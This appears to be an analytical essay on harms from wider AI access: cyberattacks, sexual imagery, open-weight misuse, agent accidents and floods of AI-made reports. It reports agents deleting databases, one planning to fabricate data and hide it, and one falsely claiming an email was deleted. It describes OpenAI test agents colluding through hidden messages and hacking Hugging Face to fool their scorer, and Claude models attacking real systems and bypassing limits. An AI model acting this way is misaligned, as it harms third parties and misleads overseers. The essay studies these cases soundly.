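On 5 December the FBI extended its November warning from ARTEX to automated attack tools in general. It said hackers had been using AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. In *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, Skinner (2026) notes that the FBI did not say which American agencies the hackers had targeted or who was responsible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American government networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

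Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to the Hindustan Times article *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of a series of outages at Microsoft and federal agencies that autumn to technical faults.

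### How much of the rise AI caused

Attackers are certainly using AI. Investigators have examined control panels that attackers were running, and Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy computers. It is much less certain how many of the autumn's breaches would have happened without AI.

In Japan, the link to AI is mostly inferred from timing. Jiji Press wrote only that the spread of AI "may be contributing" to the increase. The increase may have other causes. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that breaches through outside contractors have also surged, and a single break-in at a contractor could lead many of its customers to file reports. Companies may also have found older breaches because they checked their systems more carefully after reading about other victims. Neither explanation rules out AI, since AI agents may be good at finding weak contractors.

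Technical traces are more direct evidence, but they are unreliable. ARTEX sometimes leaves the word "artex" in the labels that a program sends to the computers it contacts. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that attackers can change these labels to something that sounds harmless, such as "security-scan". Counting the traces would therefore miss the more careful attackers.

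Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*. In the year to August 2026 it handled 80, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. If the agency used the same definition in both years, serious attacks fell by about 60% while AI models were becoming much better at hacking, which suggests that serious attacks don't automatically rise as models improve. The period ended just before the rise that the NCSC reported in November, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

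AI can also increase the number of break-ins without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal attacks ten companies a month by hand and gets into one in 50, which is one break-in every five months. If AI agents let the same criminal attack 1,000 companies a month with the same success rate, there would be 20 break-ins a month. The simple formula for the harm that access adds would not include this increase, because it counts only one attempt per attacker.

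This would explain how attacks could rise sharply without new weaknesses or techniques, and why some campaigns move so fast. The Vanguard USA cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Chinese state hackers were already very capable, and Axios notes that they had kept access to American infrastructure for years without needing AI. AI probably helps them mainly by letting them attack more targets at once.

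The attackers' choice of model is some evidence that access matters as well as capability. The FBI found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, reasonably capable and apparently helped anyone who described the work as a penetration test. The attackers didn't need the most capable model. But DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing their weights, so the attackers may not have used downloaded copies.

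Criminals also gained access to closed models. Amazon's decoys recorded a campaign in which thieves stole the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used those keys to run agents that searched for more keys. A thief with a stolen key looks like a paying customer to the developer, at least until someone notices, so checks on new customers do not stop the thief.

### Sexual imagery

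The role of AI is much easier to establish in sexual images of children, because analysts can often tell from an image or its context that it is AI-made. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds such material online and has it removed, confirmed 245 reports containing AI-made images in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law.

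The number of videos doesn't show how many people are making them, since one offender can produce hundreds. It also depends on how much time analysts spend searching. But an increase of more than 260 times is too large to be explained by a more thorough search. Video generators improved greatly over the same period, so both better models and wider access probably contributed.

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had singled out such models as a considerable risk.

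Closed systems can also cause this harm on a very large scale. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the original photograph. The New York Times counted more than four million images of all kinds that Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December, compared with about 300,000 in the nine days before.

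The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The larger figure includes pictures of adults in swimwear, and it doesn't measure how many images were of real people who had not consented. Even if only a tenth were, that would be 300,000 images.

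xAI could still change Grok because it hosted the system. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public replies, and on 14 January it said it would stop all users from using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualised images of people after telling it that those people did not consent.

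xAI had far more control over Grok than anyone has over an altered open-weight model, but it used that control late and incompletely. Its conduct fits Merton's "immediacy of interest" better than ignorance, since apps for undressing people in photographs had been notorious for years. The episode is a weak example of a maker losing control, because the company could have turned the feature off on the first day.

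### Biology

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reports. The company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen the model's safeguards. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs Claude on a closed system.

The phrase "could support" covers a wide range of behaviour and doesn't establish that anyone intended to make a weapon or came closer to making one. Anthropic has good reason to keep the details private, since they might help someone else, but outsiders therefore have to rely on its judgement. The company also sells closed models, so it benefits from evidence that hosting makes abuse easier to detect. But it had little to gain from telling customers that people had misused its product in this way.

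When Anthropic bans an account, its user can still switch to an open-weight model, which might be about half a year behind and whose refusals are easy to remove. If the banned users did this, the ban only delayed them or left them with a weaker assistant. The report to the authorities may therefore have mattered more, because investigators can follow a person from one model to another.

### Open-weight models on the internet

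Researchers have studied how people use downloaded models by looking for computers whose owners have left a model open to strangers. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to search for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

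Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. About 36% turned up in only one observation, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Almost half were set up to let the model use other software, for example to run code.

The researchers could read the owners' standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity, such as fraud, harassment or hacking. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 computers with standard instructions that told the model to drop its safety limits. That is about 0.1% of the total, but it is a minimum because the researchers couldn't read most of the instructions.

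The 7.5% figure is based on models' instructions, which show what an owner prepared a model to do. It is not the share of people using open-weight models who are criminals, or the share of models that were used to attack someone. A fraudster can also use a model whose instructions look innocent. The sample includes only computers that were open to strangers, and a competent criminal would probably keep the model private, so the true share of misuse could be higher or lower.

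The owners may also have had no part in any misuse. Strangers can send requests to an exposed computer without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these machines to write large amounts of spam or fraudulent messages. More than half of the computers were on home internet or similar networks, which often makes it hard to identify the owner or ask for the machine to be secured.

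CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to remove their refusals. People often upload the same model in several sizes and compressed formats, so the total may include duplicates, and it misses altered models with other names. It shows that a person who wants a model without refusals can easily find one, but not what people do with these models.

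Downloads are an even worse measure of misuse. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month. A company's computers may download the same model many times, and thousands of people can use one downloaded copy or pass it on without another download. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that never refuses, such as testing a company's defences or writing crime fiction.

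If one in 100,000 downloads of gpt-oss-120b led to an attack, there would be 30 attacks a month, but if one in ten million did, there would be about one every three months. We can't tell from the number of downloads which rate is closer to the truth.

There is better evidence that some hostile groups use open models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, which saves the hackers from developing their own. Wider access made this misuse easier, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the models have added to what Russian intelligence could already do.

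### Where misuse grew with access, and where it didn't

The evidence that wider access raises misuse is strongest for sexual imagery. Before Grok, people who wanted to make such pictures had to find a special app or learn to use an open-weight generator. X gave millions of people a free tool on a site where they were already looking at photographs of other people. The number of people willing to humiliate someone is unlikely to have grown much in nine days, so the surge probably came mostly from convenience, publicity and imitation.

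The case that wider access makes harm more likely is weaker for hacking, but still fairly good. ARTEX made capable agents easy to direct, hackers adopted it within weeks, and government agencies in two countries then reported widespread AI-assisted attacks. But new models, cheaper computing and new attack programs all arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of access. The fall in Britain's most serious attacks before September is also evidence against a simple rule that more access means more damage.

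Some of the most feared harms have not appeared in the public record. Anthropic's disclosure did not describe a biological attack, and no publicly confirmed biological attack has depended on help from an AI model. The FBI has warned of attacks on organisations in critical industries, but stealing data from an electricity company is very different from cutting off the power. The NCSC still describes AI attacks on British critical infrastructure as likely by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

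The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that one is hard to cause, but it doesn't rule out rare events. If AI-assisted biological attacks happened at random and averaged one a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 37% in a given year and 5% over three years. If they averaged one every ten years, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 74%. The models that most worry biologists are less than three years old, so there has been even less time to learn from experience with them.

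## Accidents when people with good intentions use AI

Nearly everyone who uses AI means no harm, so accidents could far outnumber attacks even if tasks rarely go wrong. Some of the best-documented accidents happened to AI developers while they were testing their own models.

### How a harmless request causes damage

Most serious accidents on record involve agents, which can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's bad choice can take effect at once, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

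Users often leave out a limit because they take it for granted. Few people would think to tell a human assistant not to invent evidence in a murder case, for example. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for tips about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

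The website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. But the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September and didn't tell the police until 7 October.

People also give agents wider permissions than the task needs, usually because narrow ones take longer to set up. A digital key made for managing web addresses may also let its holder delete a database, and an agent that finds the key can do anything the key allows.

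Other errors do damage because the user can't recognise them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) describes an agent that failed to find some historical data. In its working notes, it proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. A specialist might have noticed that the numbers were wrong, but most users would have had no reason to doubt them.

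Finally, an agent may work around an obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic calls this "persistence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Developers want some persistence, because an assistant that gave up at the first error message would be useless. In another case, reported by Mediafax, an OpenAI model received a photograph as part of a task and put it on the public internet without permission so that it could run an image search, which then failed.

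### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but nothing blocked changes he hadn't approved. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. He later recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

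PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, had a worse accident on 24 April 2026. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's entire live database in nine seconds. The agent used a key that was meant for managing web addresses but turned out to permit almost anything. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars.

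PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, recovered its data. Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has closed this gap. The change protects customers whichever model they use, including an open-weight model that no developer can correct. It would also help when a person types the wrong command.

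Data deleted by an AI agent isn't always fully recoverable. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unlimited rights. In September, an agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that point to other folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Because of junctions, a program that seems to be clearing out a temporary folder may be emptying an important one.

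People also delete data by mistake without AI. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores programmers' code, deleted data from the wrong server late at night, and the company permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database. Several of its backup methods turned out not to work. An AI agent can make the same mistake in seconds for someone who has never managed a database and doesn't know which backups to check.

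### Software that nobody has read

A user who can't read code can now describe an application and have a model build it. This produces a less visible kind of accident, because an insecure program usually works normally until somebody attacks it.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an example of such an accident. Its founder said he had not written any of its code. The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held about 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 email addresses. The database lacked rules about which records each visitor could see. Someone who tests a site by clicking on buttons can't tell whether it has such rules. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of hearing from Wiz, but it couldn't be sure that nobody else had copied the data.

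In 2025, a researcher scanned 1,645 applications made with Lovable, a tool that builds software from a user's description, and found that 170 (about 10%) exposed data to outsiders. Unlike most reports of this kind, the scan shows how many applications did not have the fault. But the researcher checked for only one sort of flaw, so more than 10% may have been insecure in some way.

Laboratory tests find higher rates. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, 89 tasks chosen because programmers often introduce security flaws in them. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. People might have failed as often on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that AI is worse than people.

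Two experiments compared the security of code written with and without an AI assistant, and their results differ. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people to solve security-related programming problems. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. The students with AI produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because Perry and colleagues' problems included encryption, where a plausible answer can be badly wrong, while a shopping list mainly requires careful handling of memory.

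Both experiments tested assistants that completed a programmer's code or answered questions. Agents now write whole features by themselves. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave agents 200 requests from real open-source projects. They chose requests where human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability, so the human score on this test was zero by design. With Claude 4 Sonnet, an agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%, which means about five in six of the working solutions contained a flaw.

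These studies suggest that AI-written code is often insecure, and that human code often is too. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But wider access can increase harm even if AI writes code as safely as a professional does. Someone who can't program can now use AI to put an application online in an afternoon and fill it with customers' data. Before, they would have built nothing, or hired a person who might have reviewed the work.

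### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a safety test. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's builders had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also given the agents far more computing power for reasoning than its customers can buy.

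OpenAI invited the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could generate the hidden text for any task without solving it.

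The agents' written reasoning then turned to how their answers would be scored. They had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack that broke into Hugging Face's computers, mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never implemented that check.

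The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. In a separate summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The rest came mostly from the research model.

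OpenAI acknowledges that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator control of a computer cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

METR's account is strongest on what the agents did and why. Its investigators read the unedited reasoning from about 1,300 runs and took no payment. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. The best evidence on the safeguards is OpenAI's own timeline, which is unflattering to the company.

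| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an accidentally impossible spreadsheet task tries to break through the restrictions on its internet access |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents, and they decide that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and staff discover that agents have taken it over |
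| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

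### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's accidents involved fewer agents but a similar failure of isolation. In seven test runs, Claude models attacked real organisations while trying to complete hacking exercises built by an outside company. The instructions for every exercise said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to it. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September 2026.

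| Model | What it did to real systems | What its reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept asserting that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
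| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Each of these accidents had several of the usual causes. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack, the connection gave the model far more access than the exercise required, and the model kept going when it met an obstacle.

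In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue. It also concedes that it relied too heavily on the models' own account of what they believed.

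Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. So a stated limit helps, though more with some models than with others.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on its browsing tool. In one case it submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic judged the practical effect of all these cases to be minimal. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic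 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### Agents with real tools under observation

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had their own email accounts, storage and ability to run commands. Some of the researchers made ordinary requests, and others tried to cause trouble. One agent was asked to delete a confidential email but had no tool for deleting a single message. It wiped its local email set-up instead and reported that the secret was gone, though the message was still on the provider's server. The study shows that such accidents can happen, but it did not estimate how often.

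Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case in a more dangerous setting. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Anthropic later built a simulation based on Mythos 5's original attack. The task in the simulation could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

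### Whether expertise prevents accidents

Expertise helps prevent some kinds of accidents, but restricting powerful models to experts would prevent most accidents only if they came mainly from ignorance. A professional programmer can spot insecure code, create an access key that works on only one system, and keep backups where an agent can't reach them. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote code with fewer flaws.

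But few people know more about AI agents than the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their accidents had wider effects than most ordinary users' accidents. At OpenAI, different employees had noticed the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of an internal service days or weeks before the attack. The authority to stop the tests lay with the leaders responsible for responding to incidents, and OpenAI says they did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication.

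Experts also take risks that ordinary users don't. They test the most capable models, give them harder tasks and more time, and switch off the safeguards to measure what the models can do. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the company's three main incidents. A customer of a hosted service may therefore be better protected from this kind of accident than the people who built the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model without such filters lacks that protection and usually lacks the expertise too.

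Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so limiting public access would not have prevented it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such an accident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and killing people on the ground.

Experts' accidents may be reported more often than other people's, so the published cases do not show that experts are more accident-prone. Anthropic and OpenAI keep records of what their agents do, search them and publish some of what they find. A hobbyist who loses a folder of photographs may tell nobody, and the owner of an insecure application may never learn that someone has copied its data.

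### Small, reversible and hard to count

Defenders of wide access can reply that most of these accidents did little lasting damage. Lemkin and PocketOS recovered their data, and a spam flag stopped the false tip. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays a report by Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved problematically. As far as anyone knew, most had caused no real harm. People also learn from such accidents, as when Replit and Railway made their services safer within days.

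This is a good reply for lost data but a poor one for leaked data, because a company can restore a database from a copy but can't undo a stranger's seeing a customer's address. Some of the good outcomes also owed a lot to luck. The false tip was harmless because a filter happened to catch it, and PocketOS depended on a recovery that Railway had not promised. The internal Claude model that stopped its own attack continued it in most of the reruns.

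The number of incidents alone doesn't show how common accidents are. That requires a rate, which is the number of accidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. The rate can vary enormously depending on which occasions are counted, as Anthropic's search for break-ins shows.

| What Anthropic counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs that could have reached the internet, first search | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
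| Transcripts with signs of internet access, wider search | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The incident counts come from Anthropic's July disclosure and its September assessment. The last rate looks the most reassuring, but it is the least informative because a model with no internet connection can't break into anyone's computer. The three incidents in the first row were six attacks, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs that were counted as one incident. Counting attacks instead of incidents doubles the rate.

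Even a very low rate can mean many accidents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, reports that less than 0.01% of the model's responses circumvented a restriction. If a service produced a billion responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100,000 circumventions a day. Most would be trivial, like using a link shortener, so rates also need to be broken down by severity to be useful.

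Tests can't easily supply the missing numbers, because they may understate or overstate the danger. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that its models might behave this badly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, however, describes models that often reason about how testers are judging them, and finds that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Developers can find out whether a test understates or overstates the danger only by monitoring real use, which they can do for hosted models but not for downloaded ones.

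Some signs suggest that accident rates are falling. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour in 2.15% of the working summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra, an eightfold drop. If the overall accident rate fell that much while use grew tenfold, the number of accidents would still rise by a quarter. But OpenAI warned that its published incidents are individual cases and don't measure frequency, and progress isn't steady from one model to the next. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on Anthropic's tests for recklessness and biased reasoning.

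Records of these accidents may improve. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after Anthropic's October report, the American government said AI companies must notify the organisations their models affect. Neither measure would record how many tasks went well or how often people doing the same work delete the wrong database.

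## Harms that arise when millions of people use the same AI

Many uses of AI can together cause harm even when each one goes well, and a log of accidents would not include that harm. People may each do a small harm to somebody else, rely on a model with the same hidden fault, or take similar ideas from it.

### Reports that are cheap to send and slow to check

Writing a security report used to take a lot of effort, which limited how many people sent one. AI has removed most of that effort, but the recipient still has to check whether the report is correct.

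Volunteers and a few paid staff maintain curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, which has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. For years the project paid a bounty to anyone who found a security flaw. Bounties work badly when reports cost almost nothing to write. If a chatbot can write a report for a dollar and the reward is $500, sending reports is profitable even if only one in 400 is right, and the maintainers have to read the 399 that are wrong.

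Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, described one AI-generated vulnerability report in slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the sender's AI had made up the crash and the technical evidence for it. curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

False reports had practically disappeared by the spring, which Stenberg credits mainly to better AI tools (Elektroniktidningen, *New problem*). But the maintainers' work increased, because they can't dismiss a report that is probably true. By May, more than one report was arriving a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). The project accepted none in July so that its maintainers could rest (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). In October, Stenberg's weekly newsletter (2026) described a spell of about ten new reports a day. If each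 took three hours to assess, ten a day would occupy nearly four people full time, and Stenberg says some reports take days.

Most of those sending reports were helping. In late October curl's maintainers signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which soon sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were real security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing, though few needed the urgent treatment given to security flaws.

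Maintainers of other projects say that several people often report the same flaw within days. This is encouraging because, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero days, defenders gain when everyone tends to find the same flaws. But they gain only after someone has fixed the flaws, and people who can fix them are now scarcer than people who can find them.

Since 26 October, the curl project has handled its less serious flaws in public to share the work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Well-meaning people therefore made curl's users a little less safe in the short run while improving the program.

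### Courts

Courts have the same problem, but here the people filing often have a good deal at stake. For two decades, people without a lawyer brought about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts. In the 2025 financial year they brought 16.8%. Activity in these cases during their first 180 days rose by 158% per court. The figures come from a study of 4.5 million cases by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, the abstract of which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* (2026).

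There is fairly good evidence that AI caused much of this. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. The detector flagged one in 800 from before 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The increase was concentrated in cases with formulaic paperwork, such as consumer credit disputes, and didn't appear in patent law, where a chatbot helps a beginner less.

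A judge in Washington state told Law360 (*Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*) that people who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes, which she called "both a blessing and a curse". In Vermont, cases filed without a lawyer rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. Nearly all the growth came from people asking the court to make the immigration service deal with long-delayed applications. This is a proper use of the court, but judges have no more hours than before, so other people may wait longer.

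Shah and Levy found little change in how such cases end. If most of the new cases were baseless, a larger share would probably fail, so this is some evidence that AI has helped people bring ordinary claims as well as baseless ones.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about citations invented by AI. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. About 60% of the American cases involved people without a lawyer.

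Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The list therefore misses any fake that nobody noticed, and it can grow because judges are checking more carefully. Each fake is one person's mistake, but false citations look exactly like real ones, so together they force judges and opposing lawyers to look up citations they would once have trusted.

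### A hobby that lost its scoreboard

The damage at decomp.dev was social. The site tracked hobbyist projects to rebuild the source code of old video games and showed each project's progress as a percentage. In October 2026 its creator, Luke Street, announced that he was closing the public index and leaderboard. New projects can't join, but existing ones keep their pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*.

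Raising a decompilation project's completion percentage used to take months of skilled work. AI made this easy, and some people copied other teams' unfinished projects and completed them with AI, contributing little in return. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* quotes Street's complaint that such copies were "tearing apart our community fabric". But Street also thinks that AI speeds up the work considerably when a person guides it. He didn't ban AI because he felt that one hobbyist shouldn't have to judge hundreds of projects.

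This is the weakest evidence of harm of these cases, because people are now rebuilding games faster than ever. The hobbyists who enjoyed doing it slowly have lost something, but it is hard to say how much that loss matters compared with the extra games.

Street, the courts and curl all responded by limiting what people could submit or by penalising bad submissions. In October curl cut the number of proposed changes a contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Such limits work equally well against closed and open-weight models. They also don't require the recipient to prove that AI wrote anything, but they can exclude good work along with the bad.

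### One fault in a thousand places

Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different financial adviser, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of giving ruinous advice. About ten people will be ruined. The number will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, and the chance that nobody is ruined is about 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose all 1,000 consult the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that ruins everyone who consults it. The expected number of people ruined is still ten, but there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 are ruined and a 99% chance that nobody is.

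Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of receiving bad advice, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the variance of the number of errors is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*].

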